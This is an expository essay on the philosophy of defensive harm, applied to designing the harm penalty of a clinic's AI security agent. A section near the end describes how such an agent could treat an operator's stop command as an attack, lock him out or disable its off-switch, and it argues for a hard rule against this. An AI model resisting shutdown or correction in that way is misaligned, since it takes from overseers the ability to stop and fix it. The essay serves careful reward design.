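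Fabre's other objection concerns when the duty begins. Quong thinks that if Albert attacks Betty at a party and she can leave safely, she wrongs him by staying to kill him. But if she knows beforehand that he will attack her, she may go to the party anyway and kill him if she must. Otherwise, victims of domestic abuse would wrong their abusers whenever they failed to avoid angering them. Quong argues that Albert can't demand that Betty stay away, since he is the one who makes her presence dangerous. He compares Albert with a kidnapper who tells parents that their child's survival is up to them.

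Fabre replies that this explanation also applies during the attack. A man who punches his partner and then puts a knife to her throat decides at each stage to continue. He can't insist that she run away when he could stop. Fabre therefore accepts that Betty doesn't wrong Albert by killing him in either case, but leaves open whether the killing is justified overall. She limits the argument to attacks that the attacker can still stop, which excludes someone who has already fired a gun.

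Her distinction gives an odd result for the clinic. On her argument, an intruder deleting records by hand can't demand the milder defence, because he could stop at any moment, but an intruder who has started a program he can no longer call off can demand it. He would be better protected because he had made his attack impossible to stop, so a designer has good reason not to copy the distinction into the penalty.

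Fabre treats mistaken attackers differently. Suppose Betty knows that if she goes to a party, Albert will mistake her for her violent twin sister and attack her in what he believes is self-defence. If she goes anyway and kills him, she wrongs him, because she could have spared him with little sacrifice and he would never have attacked if he had known who she was. On this view, the clinic doesn't have to take its website offline to avoid provoking a spiteful intruder, but it should make some effort to avoid a clash with the hospital technician once the agent knows about his mistake. For instance, the agent could telephone the hospital or disconnect the server that has alarmed him.

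### How each view would change the penalty

The table below translates the four views into rules for the exempt part of an attacker's losses. The translations are original to this reference. Under every rule, losses above the attacker's proportionality ceiling still count in full.

| View | Liable in Jump? | Liable in Poison? | Losses that go uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internalism | No | No | Those a necessary defence would have caused |
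| Standard externalism | Yes | Yes | Any, even if they protect nobody |
| Frowe's view | Yes | No | Those that help to stop the attack, even if a milder defence would do |
| Humanitarian right | Partly | Partly | As for externalism, except that serious harm the agent could cheaply avoid counts as a failure to rescue |

None of the four supports full exclusion, because it sets no limit on how much the AI may harm an attacker. In Slap, the AI would incur no penalty for killing Angela to prevent a slap.

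Internalism corresponds to the bounded exemption, though McMahan considers a possible exception. In Paraplegia, Threatener's slight negligence will leave Victim paralysed unless she defends herself. She can kill him, which is certain to save her, or use a harmless defence with a 99.9% chance of success. The extra 0.1% doesn't justify killing him, so the killing is unnecessary. But it would still reduce her risk, so McMahan considers whether Threatener could be liable to it. He doubts this, because death seems disproportionate to a 0.1% risk of paralysis. If a designer accepted the exception, the penalty would exclude Threatener's death, and an agent protecting Victim would kill him to eliminate the 0.1% risk.

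### After the attack stops, or when nothing can stop it

On McMahan's view, an attacker regains his protection as soon as harming him no longer prevents harm to anyone else. In the two-bullet version of Second Leg, firing the second bullet wrongs Threatener because the first has already stopped him. Quong and Fabre agree that even a justified defence can leave the intended victim of the attack with duties afterwards. If Betty shoots Albert in the chest to stop him from killing her, and he will bleed to death unless she calls an ambulance, she must call one.

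An account lock with no end date is like the single bullet that passes through both legs, because the command that stops the deletion also shuts the intruder out for years after the danger has passed. The bounded exemption covers the lock only for as long as it protects the records. If the intruder is likely to come back, a longer lock may be necessary, but the agent first has to check whether changing the stolen password would be enough. Permanently disabling his machine needs the same justification, and the past attack alone isn't enough. Standard externalism has no such time limit, so the agent could disable the machine next month without penalty as long as the harm stayed below the ceiling.

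Some attacks would also fail even if nobody defended against them. McMahan imagines Pincher, who wants to murder Victim and wrongly believes that she is a haemophiliac who will die if he pinches her. The pinch would hurt her only for a moment, but she can prevent it only by killing him. McMahan thinks she may not kill him, even though he is as malicious as any murderer. Pincher may be liable to more harm than someone who meant only to pinch her, but not to death. So if the intruder is unknowingly deleting a test copy of the records, the agent should set his ceiling mainly by the nuisance he will cause, not by the disaster he intends.

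The right choice is less clear when the agent can stop one attacker but not save the victim. In Two Murderers, Victim has one bullet, and if she kills First Murderer, Second Murderer will kill her a moment later. Frowe thinks Victim may kill First Murderer, since this prevents that particular person from killing her. Frowe compares the case to killing a murderer when you are certain to die of an illness the next day. McMahan thinks the killing is disproportionate because it gains Victim only a moment of life. A penalty that measures the patients' losses gives McMahan's answer, because if two intruders are about to delete the same records, stopping one preserves the records for only a few seconds. To get Frowe's answer, a designer would have to set the ceiling by the right that each intruder threatens.

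Many people find it intolerable that a victim who can't win must submit. Daniel Statman suggests that attackers threaten their victims' moral standing as well as their bodies, and that a victim can defend her standing even when she can't save her life. The Philosophers' Magazine article accepts this for culpable attackers but limits the harm to something moderate, such as a broken wrist, well short of blindness or death. It adds that even an internalist could accept this harm as necessary, since it serves a different defensive aim. An AI's own standing isn't under attack when it defends a patient's records, and it may not know whether the patient would want it to retaliate for her. If a designer exempted this kind of harm anyway, the AI could damage an intruder's machine even when doing so wouldn't protect the records.

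Harm meant to deter needs a separate justification from defence. McMahan thinks a person can be liable to harm as a reprisal, but only if the harm will deter someone. It also can't be much greater than the harm it responds to, or excessive compared with the deterrence it is likely to achieve. An agent that quietly wipes the intruder's machine after the attack fails the first condition, because nobody else learns of it and the intruder may not know why it happened. Punishment for its own sake would depend on whether the attacker deserves it. An exemption for defence covers neither deterrence nor punishment. This is true even on Steinhoff's view that a culpable attacker also forfeits his rights against proportionate harm that isn't defensive, because losing a right against harm doesn't justify the harm.

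### Whether the dispute changes what the agent does

Internalists and externalists both forbid unnecessary harm, so an agent built on either view would move the records and leave the intruder's machine alone. The two sides would differ only over whether the intruder could complain, resist or claim compensation if the agent wiped his machine. It might therefore seem that a designer could ignore the dispute.

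This is true of the complete theories in simple cases like Jump, but not of a penalty based only on their accounts of liability. An externalist thinks that wiping the machine violates a general duty even though it doesn't wrong the intruder. If the designer exempts all proportionate harm and leaves out the general duty, the agent will wipe the machine whenever that is even slightly faster than moving the records. The designer has to add the duty separately, perhaps by counting needless harm to attackers at a low rate.

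The rate then matters whenever the harsher defence has some other benefit. In Conflict, an agent that gives the extra harm to Albert little weight will sacrifice his limbs to save Betty's, while one that gives it the full weight of a rights violation won't. An externalist could raise the weight until both agents made the same choice, but would then have to explain why harm that violates nobody's rights should count as much as harm that does.

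The views can also disagree about how far the agent may go to restrain a defender. In one version of McMahan's retreat case, Threatener attacks because of an honest mistake, and Victim knows this but kills him instead of leaving. McMahan thinks a third party may kill Victim to prevent this, because Victim is now the more responsible of the two. On an externalist view that still makes Threatener liable, the third party may use only the lesser force allowed for enforcing a duty against needless harm. Suppose a clinic administrator knows about the hospital technician's mistake and is about to destroy the technician's machine out of spite, when unplugging a cable would be enough. An agent following McMahan could do considerably more harm to the administrator to prevent this than one following Frowe.

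Even compensation can affect the agent's choices, because the agent may be the one who has to provide it. Suppose the agent has needlessly wiped the intruder's machine and later finds that it can recover his photographs with an hour's work. On McMahan's view, the clinic owes him at least part of what he lost, so the agent has a reason of justice to recover the photographs. On Frowe's view, he has no claim to compensation. Returning the photographs may still be decent, but the agent could spend the hour on something else.

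## Defending others, and whether the AI may defend itself

The clinic's agent acts for the patients whose medical records are being deleted. It looks after those records but isn't a victim itself. In most of the cases so far, a victim defends himself, and an outsider might not be allowed to do everything a victim may do.

Judith Jarvis Thomson sees little difference between defending oneself and defending others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view, harming an attacker is justified because he has lost his right against it. That is an "entirely impersonal" fact, so anyone in a suitable position may act on it. If a patient may end the intruder's session, so may her doctor, a stranger or a program. The exemption for an attacker's losses then applies whenever he threatens anyone who isn't liable to defensive harm.

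Outsiders seem equally able to appeal to a lesser-evil justification, but their options can differ from the victim's. In an example from *Necessity and Other-Defence*, a man stuck on a trolley track can save himself only by diverting the trolley into five bystanders, which he may not do. A rescuer can send it down a third track, where it will only bruise someone, and she ought to. Her permission comes from the man's right not to be harmed, not from a permission to defend himself. So a designer should base the exemption on what the agent can do and whom that would hurt, even if the victim had no permissible way to defend himself.

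### Favouring yourself, or having someone do it for you

Some permissions seem to belong only to the victim. If you and two strangers are drowning, and you can save either yourself or both of them, you may save yourself. But a lifeguard who doesn't know any of you should presumably save the two strangers.

Philosophers first used this permission to explain why people needn't make great sacrifices to help others. Nancy Davis and Jonathan Quong, among others, think it can also justify harming someone who isn't liable. On this view, the man in the well may vaporize Falling Person because his own life is at stake, even though she keeps all her rights. She may fight back because her life is at stake too.

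It is hard to stop the permission to favour yourself from justifying too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why it wouldn't allow a starving person to eat a baby. Defenders of the permission have added principles to rule out such cases, but the results still conflict with common opinion in many others. Hosein rejects the idea that favouring yourself can weaken other people's rights, arguing that you may steal no more of someone's money for yourself than for a stranger. A starving man may steal bread, but surely he may also steal it for a starving stranger, so that example doesn't support the idea either.

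If the permission exists, it matters for people like the receptionist whom the explosion is throwing against the switch. Suppose closing the steel cover would only bruise her hand, a loss of 10 points, and harm the agent causes counts five times, so her bruise counts as 50. If one patient stands to lose 40 points, the agent should leave the cover open. But the patient might be permitted to give her own loss one and a half times its normal weight, which raises it to 60. The patient could then close the cover herself, while the agent, as an outsider, could not.

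Bazargan, writing as Bazargan-Forward (2018), argues that people can give this permission to a proxy, who may then do for them what would otherwise be wrong. One objection is that a permission to favour yourself gives a reason only to you, but he thinks people have a right to pass it on. Ordinary opinion about hired protection gives him some support. Steinhoff (2016), in *The Liability of Justified Attackers*, quotes lecture notes in which McMahan found it hard to believe that civilians may defend themselves but the people they have paid to protect them may not help.

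Even if Bazargan-Forward is right, it doesn't follow that the clinic's agent should favour the patient. The receptionist has the same permission and could ask the agent to favour her. If it gave both women one and a half times their normal weight, the bruise would count as 75 against the patient's 60, and the cover would stay open. If each woman had her own agent, one agent could permissibly try to close the cover while the other permissibly tried to stop it. A designer therefore has good reason to leave this kind of partiality out of an agent that serves many people.

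Seth Lazar instead bases partiality on duties to people with whom the defender has a special relationship. These duties give those people's interests extra weight in deciding what the lesser evil is. It is unclear whether a program installed by a clinic could have such a relationship with the clinic's patients. If it could, it might also have one with the receptionist, who works there.

### When the victim refuses help

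Several philosophers think that a victim's refusal to be defended can make it wrong for others to harm her attacker, but they disagree about why. Cécile Fabre holds that the right to use defensive force belongs to the victim first, and that other people have it only if she transfers it. David Clark holds that a victim can give the attacker back his right not to be harmed, because his liability comes from her rights. Jonathan Parry holds that nobody may act for another person's good against her will, so a defender can't justify harming the attacker by citing a benefit that the victim has refused.

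If each patient had to transfer her right to the agent before it could act, the agent might have to contact 5,000 people while the intruder deleted their files. A more plausible view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a defender may act unless the victim has validly refused. Under that view, the clinic could record refusals in advance, as hospitals do for some treatments.

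Others deny that the decision is the victim's alone. Her life may have value that anyone is permitted to protect, or wrongdoing may be bad in itself, whatever she thinks of it. But these reasons also have to be strong enough to justify the harm. Preventing wrongdoing for its own sake seems a weak reason to damage someone's machine when the only person whose file is at risk has asked the agent not to.

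The question is harder when only some victims refuse. In the case Abuse, a man is beating his five adult children, and you can rescue them only by harming him. Four competently refuse your help and one accepts. Most people think you may still step in, so a majority vote is the wrong test. One response is that a single willing victim is always enough. Parry proposes instead that the defender ignore the benefits to those who refused and ask whether the defence is still proportionate. In Abuse it is, because protecting the one who accepts would justify the harm to the father.

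Parry's rule makes a difference when the defence also harms a bystander. In Elevator, an attacker is sawing through the cable of a lift with five people inside. A rescuer can kill him with a grenade, but the blast will also kill a bystander. Suppose throwing the grenade is permissible to save five people but not four. Under Parry's rule, if one of the five refuses to be defended, the rescuer must not throw it, and the other four die.

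The penalty can reproduce both results. Suppose the agent can stop the intruder only by locking out the night nurse, whose loss of 10 points counts as 50. Five patients stand to lose 12 points each, or 60 in total, so the agent should act. If one of them refuses to be defended, the total falls to 48 and the agent should not act. If stopping the intruder didn't harm the nurse, one willing patient could be enough, provided that the harm to the intruder was proportionate to that patient's loss alone. Parry has replied to the complaint that this gives one person a veto over the rescue of many. One refusal can block the rescue only when the case for harming the bystander was already close, so the veto is less strange than it looks.

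### Leaving the defence to a person

Someone else may also be a better defender than the agent. In *Necessity and Other-Defence*, the rescuer's spike strip made the pedestrian's grenade unnecessary because the strip would stop the car with less harm. By the same rule, the agent must leave the intruder to anyone who can and will stop him with less harm.

This also applies when the two defences would hurt different bystanders. In one of the paper's cases, if the victim saves himself, a bystander will lose two toes, and if a rescuer saves him, a different bystander will lose one. The victim should leave it to the rescuer, because neither bystander has a better claim to be spared. So if the agent would have to lock out three nurses and a technician only one, the agent should leave the defence to the technician, even if that one nurse is not among the three.

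The agent may not know whether the technician will act in time. The paper suggests that how long a defender must wait depends on how bad the threat is and how much harm waiting could avoid. Suppose a trolley is about to kill a man, and a rescuer seems to be taking her time. He may divert the trolley, even though this will break a bystander's leg. But if the trolley would only break his legs, and diverting it would break the bystander's foot, he may have to risk waiting, since his legs will heal. By the same reasoning, the agent should wait longer for the technician when the clinic can restore the records from a backup than when a surgeon needs them within minutes. The defender may also have to persuade the other person to act, if that isn't too burdensome. A program can usually do this by sending an alert.

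The designer would build this into the bounded exemption by basing the exempt harm on the mildest defence that anyone can and will carry out. If the agent wipes the intruder's machine while a technician is reaching for the network cable, only the harm that unplugging the cable would have done to the intruder is exempt. A technician who could have helped but is asleep with her phone off doesn't affect the calculation.

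### When the person posing the threat is justified

Sometimes the person about to cause harm is right to do so. In Defensive Trolley, a version of Trolley, Workman can throw a grenade at Engineer. Engineer is a justified threatener, McMahan's term in *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners* for someone whose action is morally justified but infringes the rights of the people it harms.

In McMahan's main example, five airmen on a humanitarian mission will save 100 civilians by bombing a target, but the debris will kill five villagers in a neutral country. Most people he has asked think the villagers may shoot the plane down with their anti-aircraft gun, and he once agreed. He now leans towards the view that they may not, though he doesn't claim his arguments are decisive.

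McMahan is more sympathetic to defences that hurt nobody. Suppose Workman had a switch that would turn the trolley towards himself. He wouldn't have to use it, so it seems plausible that he may also jam Engineer's switch to stop her from turning the trolley towards him. McMahan adds that preventing a rescue is easier to justify than killing. You may not throw a grenade at an attacker if it will also kill two bystanders, but it seems you may kill an attacker who is a surgeon, even if two patients will die tomorrow because nobody else can operate on them.

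McMahan thinks that Engineer and the airmen are not liable. His reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that justice gives no reason to direct unavoidable harm towards people who are acting rightly. Quong agrees that they aren't liable, but his reason is that they don't treat their victims as lacking rights.

Steinhoff replies that the villagers have done nothing to forfeit their right to defend themselves, and asks why they should lose it while keeping their right to life. He also imagines that 500 of their neighbours, each with an anti-aircraft gun, try to protect the five. He argues that on McMahan's account all 500 would become liable, and the airmen would be allowed to kill them all to save 100 civilians. McMahan's later proposal for a separate limit on harming many attackers might block this conclusion, but it wouldn't explain why a villager who defends his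 neighbour should be liable at all.

Helen Frowe argues that Workman may not jam the switch because Engineer is required to turn the trolley, and he can't be permitted to stop her from doing what she is required to do. But most philosophers who have considered the question, including Thomson, think Engineer may turn the trolley though she doesn't have to. If they are right, Frowe needs another reason why Workman may not jam the switch.

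An agent with no connection to Workman can avoid much of this dispute. McMahan and Frowe think Workman himself may not kill Engineer. Quong thinks Workman sometimes may, but only because he may favour his own life. Steinhoff thinks Engineer is liable, but denies that liability alone justifies harming anyone, and says completely neutral outsiders have no further justification in such cases. So none of them gives the agent a reason to attack Engineer on Workman's behalf.

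### Whether an AI has anything of its own to defend

When the agent is itself the target of an attack, it is no longer a third party. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, argue that under United States law a robot is property and lacks the right to self-preservation that people have. They focus mainly on people who defend themselves against robots. In their example, a delivery-style robot quietly follows a tired pedestrian at night, keeping a safe distance, and then speeds up to pass. She could reasonably believe that she was about to be hurt, and the law may excuse her for smashing the robot even though she was wrong. Because the robot is property, she may destroy it to prevent a fairly small harm to herself.

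Zhu and colleagues state the premise about property without defending it at length, and they leave other kinds of self-defence involving robots for future work. The premise still leaves robots some protection, since the law lets people use some force to protect property. A vandal who kicks a robot to pieces wrongs its owner. A designer could let the robot lock its wheels or sound an alarm, and limit its response according to what the owner stands to lose. This would defend the owner, and it would give the robot no claim against the owner.

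The premise may not hold for every future system. In Poulsen, Byford and colleagues' *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the philosopher Alejandro Rosas expects an AI with human-level intelligence to have the status of a person, though he would still deny it the freedom to abandon moral thinking for the sake of its own interests. But people who defend their lives against murderers aren't abandoning moral thinking, so if an AI were a person, Rosas's restriction would not by itself show that it had to let someone destroy it. In the same paper, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson think that ethical machines lack the qualities that make people morally responsible, and that designers should take the blame for what their machines do.

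### The operator who stops the agent

Suppose the clinic's agent is in the middle of a long job, and its operator presses "stop" because he has noticed a mistake. If the agent's reward treats this threat to the job as an attack, the operator's losses become exempt from the harm penalty, and the agent can lock him out without penalty. Like the coffee robot that disables its off-switch, the agent would be preventing its own shutdown, but its reward would treat this as self-defence.

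The theory doesn't excuse an agent that harms someone for trying to stop its task, because an unjust threat needs a victim who isn't liable to the harm, and a task has no rights. The operator has the authority to stop the agent, and nobody has a right to have the agent finish. The designer should therefore define threats by the harm they would do to people, and never by the reward the agent would lose.

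If the agent had a right against being shut down, an operator with a good reason to stop it would be a justified threatener, and the agent would be in Workman's position. McMahan would let Workman jam Engineer's switch harmlessly, and an AI that applied this to itself would disable its off-switch. Steinhoff's view could allow it to do more. A designer who wants people to be able to correct an AI can't let the AI decide whether it may defend itself by judging its own moral status, because if it wrongly judged in its own favour, people could no longer correct the mistake.

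The rule against resisting a stop has to be a separate constraint that no amount of reward can outweigh. Counting the operator's losses in full isn't enough, because he may lose very little when his stop button fails. If finishing the job is worth 100 points to the agent and the operator's loss from the broken button counts for 5, the agent still gains 95 by breaking it.

The hardest case is an operator who is working with the intruder and stops the agent so that the deletion can continue. He threatens the patients and is liable for the same reasons as other helpers, but liability doesn't settle what the agent may do to him. Steinhoff imagines that Karl, a dictator's son, is about to slap you out of spite. If you defend yourself, his father will kill 100 innocent people. Karl couldn't complain about your defence, but you ought to take the slap. A designer can likewise accept that the corrupt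 operator has no complaint and still forbid the agent to resist him, because an agent that overrules operators it judges to be corrupt will sometimes overrule honest ones. This rule puts the patients at greater risk when the operator is corrupt, but the clinic can reduce that risk by having a separate system alert a second administrator whenever someone stops the agent during an attack.

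## When the AI cannot be sure who is attacking

An agent can misjudge ordinary users as easily as it can misjudge operators. In the example so far, the clinic's agent has known that the intruder is deleting records on purpose. A real agent would see only a login at an odd hour, a burst of delete commands, and a username that may not belong to the person typing.

### Acting on the evidence

Philosophers distinguish between what is permissible given the facts and what is permissible given the evidence. When Homeowner aims her shotgun at the murderer's innocent twin, her action is permissible given her evidence but not given the facts. Most of the debate about defensive harm concerns the facts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The legal scholar Larry Alexander pointed out in 2011 that self-defence always comes before the attack it is meant to stop, yet almost nobody had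 asked how likely that attack must be to justify it.

In *Demographic statistics in defensive decisions*, Bolinger (2019) describes the fact-relative view as roughly the view that people owe each other whatever an all-knowing, morally motivated adviser would recommend. An AI agent has no such adviser, so if its designer tells it to harm only real attackers, in practice it will harm whoever its detector labels an attacker. The designer therefore has to decide what the agent should do at each strength of evidence.

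Whether someone the agent harms by mistake has a complaint is a separate question. On some views, rights depend on the evidence, so a defender who justifiably believes that a man is about to attack her doesn't violate his rights by harming him, even if she is wrong. On Helen Frowe's 2010 account, only the permission to harm depends on the evidence. The defender may act on a reasonable belief, but she infringes the man's rights if that belief is false. A designer can follow this account by having the agent act on the evidence and basing what the clinic owes on the facts once they are known.

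US and English law differ on which mistaken beliefs excuse a defender. According to Holroyd and Picinali's *Implicit Bias, Self-Defence, and the Reasonable Person*, US law requires a belief that a reasonable person would have, while English law accepts any belief the defender genuinely holds and treats its reasonableness as evidence that it is genuine. The English test would be a poor model for software, because it would excuse every mistake caused by a badly built detector.

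### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one login session in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector flags 99% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 are hostile, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest sessions. So only about 9% of the flagged sessions are hostile (99 out of 1,098).

Suppose the agent weights harm it does to an attacker at 0.5 and harm it does to anyone else at 10, to reflect the wide margin that a lesser-evil justification requires. The expected weight on a flagged user's losses is 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.91 × 10, or about 9.1. If locking the account harms the user by 10 points, it adds about 91 to the expected penalty. If a hostile session would harm the patients by 95 points, the lock prevents an expected loss of only about 8.6, so the alarm alone does not justify locking the account.

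An agent that treated every flagged user as an attacker would instead count the lock as a harm of 5 and a benefit of 95, and would lock all 1,098 accounts.

In a simulation, the designer knows who is hostile and can calculate the reward from the facts. The agent sees only the alarm, so it learns to do what works best on average, which depends on the share of sessions that are hostile. If half the simulated sessions are hostile, perhaps because the designer wanted to give the agent more practice, a flagged session is hostile 99% of the time, and the agent learns to lock the account immediately. On the clinic's real network, it would then lock out about ten honest users for every intruder.

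### How much evidence a defence needs

Patrick Tomlin argues that it is a mistake to judge proportionality under uncertainty simply by comparing the expected harm of a defence with the expected good. In the clinic, one problem is that this comparison ignores who suffers the harm. Without the weights, a lock does 10 points of harm and prevents an expected loss of 8.6. If a hostile session threatened 120 points of harm instead of 95, the expected good would rise to about 10.8, and the agent would lock every flagged account, although 91% of the users had done nothing wrong.

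The weight given to mistakenly harming an innocent person is therefore crucial. Bolinger imagines that Defender must either seriously harm a stranger, Alan, or risk suffering a similar harm from him. If harming an innocent Alan were no worse than failing to stop an aggressive one, she could strike as soon as he was slightly more likely than not to be an aggressor. Bolinger objects that doing harm is several times harder to justify than allowing it. If doing harm counts five times as much, Alan has to be more than five times as likely to be an aggressor as not, a probability of over 83%.

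Bolinger doubts that letting Defender give her own life extra weight could make up the difference. She imagines a villain who puts Defender and Alan in a room and announces that, if both are alive in five minutes, he will toss a coin and kill Defender if it lands heads. It seems impermissible for Defender to kill Alan to escape a 50% risk of death, even if she is 60% confident that Alan arranged this.

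A designer could set a threshold and reduce protection only for people who are, say, at least 90% likely to be attackers. Seth Lazar considers thresholds in *In Dubious Battle* (2018) but rejects them in favour of decision theory, which weighs each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities. A threshold would have two drawbacks in the clinic case. Someone would lose his protection if a little extra evidence raised the probability that he is an attacker from 89% to 91%. The agent would also need as much evidence to pause a session for a minute as to wipe a machine.

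With an expected weight, protection falls gradually. The table uses the same invented numbers.

| Probability that the user is hostile | Expected weight | Cost of locking the account | Expected loss prevented | Does the agent lock it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 9.1 | 91 | 8.6 | No |
| 50% | 5.3 | 53 | 48 | No |
| 82% | 2.2 | 22 | 78 | Yes |
| 99% | 0.6 | 6 | 94 | Yes |

Locking the account becomes worthwhile at a probability of about 53%. If nothing milder would work, and wiping the machine would do the user 40 points of harm, wiping it becomes worthwhile at about 84%. A harsher defence therefore requires stronger evidence without any extra rule. But the results depend heavily on the weights. If harm to innocent people had a weight of 5 instead of 10, a probability of about 36% would be enough to lock the account.

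The expected weight reflects the chance that a person has a right not to be harmed. A defender of rights may object that an innocent person's right doesn't shrink because the evidence looks bad, but the expected weight is consistent with this. An innocent person who is harmed may still have a full claim against the clinic afterwards.

### Checking before acting

The agent can often gather more evidence before acting on the first sign of an attack. Bolinger holds that a defender may rely on an apparent sign of aggression only if she can't get better evidence, or if getting it would be unreasonably burdensome given the stakes. Otherwise, the other person can complain that she could have removed the risk to him with very little effort.

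Suppose the agent pauses each flagged session and sends a code to the user's phone. The pause counts as a tenth of a point of harm to the user. Nine in ten intruders can't supply the code, but one in fifty honest users can't either, perhaps because their phone battery is dead. About 109 of the 1,098 flagged users then fail the check, and 89 of them are hostile. Failing the check therefore raises the probability of hostility to about 82%, which is enough to justify a lock.

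The agent now locks out about 20 honest users instead of 999, but lets through about ten more intruders than if it locked every flagged account. For each flagged session, the pause and any lock together add about 3 points to the expected penalty and prevent an expected loss of about 7.7.

Pausing the session also protects the records while the agent waits for the code, and the agent can easily resume the session if the user turns out to be honest. It can't restore a machine it has wiped, even if evidence of the user's innocence arrives a minute later. If the agent can't pause the session and the deletion will finish before the code arrives, it has to decide on the evidence it has.

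### Which evidence may count against someone

The agent also has to consider where its evidence comes from. Bolinger compares two mistaken defences. In Stalker, Alex follows Dahlia at night and rushes at her to frighten her, and she uses a Taser on him. In Testimony, an extremely reliable source tells Dignitary that Alishan is an assassin and that she can survive only by disabling him before he attacks. When he approaches to shake hands, she uses a Taser on him. Neither man was going to hurt anyone. Dignitary has excellent evidence, yet most people think that she wrongs Alishan but that Dahlia doesn't wrong Alex.

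Bolinger uses a norm about signals to tell the prankster from Homeowner's innocent visitor, and the same norm separates these cases. Alex could easily have avoided looking like an attacker, but Alishan had no way of knowing that a handshake would look threatening. Testimony also shows why an agent should treat tips with care, since people can send false ones to get others labelled hostile.

Without such a norm, everyone would decide alone when to strike. People who cared least about hitting the wrong person would strike soonest and be safer than more careful people. *Reasonable Mistakes and Regulative Norms* (2017), an earlier paper by Bolinger, calls for a norm that fairly balances defenders' security against other people's claim to live without fear of mistaken defence. The norm is fair only if everyone knows what the signals are and can normally avoid giving them without undue hardship.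 She later developed the proposal into a book. According to *Rewriting Rights*, ACLS's description of the project, it is unjust to judge these mistakes one person at a time without considering which norms would best coordinate everyone.

Clinics that set up their agents separately would face the same problem, because the clinic that cared least about honest users could have the best-protected records. A shared list of signals might include deleting records in bulk without a colleague's approval, which staff can easily avoid. It shouldn't include logging in at three in the morning, because the night nurse has to do that.

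The proposal can be harsh. Suppose a villain threatens a man's family unless the man gives one of the signals. Bolinger accepts that the man is vulnerable to a mistaken defence unless the defender knows he is acting under coercion. Kimberly Ferzan would require the person who looks threatening to be culpable for creating that impression. Bolinger replies that defenders can't see other people's intentions, and people can't coordinate around a rule that depends on hidden facts. This reply is weaker for an agent that can check by sending a code or telephoning the user, but staff must still be able to predict what will make it act defensively.

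### Judging people by their group

Accurate statistics about a group can reveal very little about whether one of its members is an attacker. Bolinger examines the popular argument that a group's crime statistics help to justify defensive mistakes against its members. FBI figures for 2015 attribute about 79% of violent crimes in the United States to men. Even if a different man had committed each of those crimes, only about 950,000 of the country's 158 million men, or 0.6%, would have been violent that year. So knowing that the person behind her is a man tells a pedestrian very little about whether he will attack her. If she took the 79% as the chance that he will, she would make the same error as someone who hears that the detector catches 99% of hostile sessions and concludes that a flagged session is 99% likely to be hostile.

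Choosing the right group is also difficult. If you are grouped with 99 murderous assassins, 99% of the group is murderous, but this is no evidence that you are. Bolinger thinks that group membership helps predict someone's choices only if the two are suitably connected, for instance if the inclination that leads people to join the group also leads them to be violent. Membership in a violent gang can meet this condition, but she argues that race gives no such reason to expect violence.

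An agent can also count the same evidence twice. A motorcycle in a fleet with nine safe minivans is no safer than other motorcycles, even though 90% of the fleet's vehicles are safe. Similarly, if the clinic's detector already accounts for the country a login comes from, the agent shouldn't raise its estimate again because of that country's attack rate.

Bolinger adds that when many defenders rely on the same group statistic, innocent members of the group face the same mistake in shops, hotels and streets, because they carry their visible identity everywhere. The risk to them grows with how strongly the statistic suggests danger, and she expects it to cancel out whatever the statistic adds to the case for defence. But she doesn't show that the two are equal. The benefit depends on what is at stake in one encounter, while the risk depends largely on how many other defenders use the same statistic.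 Still, a penalty calculated one session at a time would miss this risk, which could be large if many clinics installed the same detector.

Her final argument is that facts a person can't control shouldn't decide whether he loses his right against harm, even if a statistic were strong enough to change the outcome. A designer who agrees has to keep such facts out of the detector, even if this makes it slightly less accurate.

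In several studies that Bolinger cites, participants had to distinguish people holding threatening objects from people holding harmless ones. They made more false alarms when the person pictured was black, and missed the most threats when the person was white. A detector trained on human judgements could learn the same pattern, which would not be visible in its average error rate. If the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of sessions for 90% of honest users and 5.5% for the other 10%, the overall rate is 1%. The designer therefore has to measure false alarms separately for each group.

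### What the clinic owes people it harms by mistake

Even with the phone check, the agent locks out about 20 honest users in every 100,000 sessions. On Frowe's view, each lockout infringes the user's rights even though the agent acted permissibly. The clinic therefore owes these users compensation, just as it would owe the night nurse if the agent had knowingly locked her out as the lesser evil. Bolinger would make an exception for someone who gave a clear and avoidable signal, such as a clerk who started a bulk deletion as a joke.

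The penalty can help end the harm. Suppose a locked-out user calls the clinic and proves who he is, and the probability that he is hostile falls from 82% to 1%. The weight on his losses then rises from 2.2 to 9.9, so the agent has a strong reason to unlock his account immediately. The agent can't give back the hours he lost, so the clinic has to compensate him for them. Paying for every false lock would also give the clinic a reason to improve the detector.

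## The three designs compared on one example

Suppose again that the clinic's agent knows the intruder is deleting patients' records out of spite. The records are worth 100 points to the patients. As before, losses the agent causes have a normal weight of 10. The agent has time to try only one of three defences. All the numbers are invented.

| Defence | Chance of saving the records | Loss to the intruder |
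|---|---|---|
| End the session | 60% | 2 |
| Lock the account | 95% | 10 |
| Wipe his machine | 97% | 60 |

As before, the intruder's losses leave out his disappointment that the attack failed.

### The procedure

Under the bounded exemption, the agent has to answer six questions in order.

1. *Is there an unjust threat?* The patients are about to lose their records and aren't liable to that loss, so there is. A threat to the agent's own task or reward would not qualify. Without an unjust threat, everybody's losses count in full and the procedure stops here.
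2. *Who is liable?* The intruder is liable on all four accounts of liability. Everyone else's losses keep their full weight.
3. *What is the proportionate ceiling?* Suppose the ceiling is three times the harm prevented, as in the earlier numbers for Slap. Wiping the machine prevents an expected loss of 97, so its ceiling is 291, far above the 60 points it costs him. The two milder defences pass easily. A defence that failed would drop out now, since McMahan holds that a proportionate option is always morally better than a disproportionate one.
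4. *Which defence is necessary?* The agent starts with the mildest, ending the session. Locking the account adds 35 points of expected protection and costs the intruder 8 points more. The ceiling on that extra loss is 105, so locking replaces ending the session. Wiping adds only 2 points of protection for another 50 points of loss, and the ceiling is 6. Locking is therefore the necessary defence.
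5. *What loss is exempt?* The exemption covers the 10 points that locking costs him. If the agent wipes the machine anyway, the other 50 points count in full.
6. *When does the exemption end?* It ends when the lock no longer protects the records, for instance once the clinic has changed the stolen password. If another week of the lock would cost the intruder 3 points, they add 30 to the penalty, so the agent has a reason to unlock the account.

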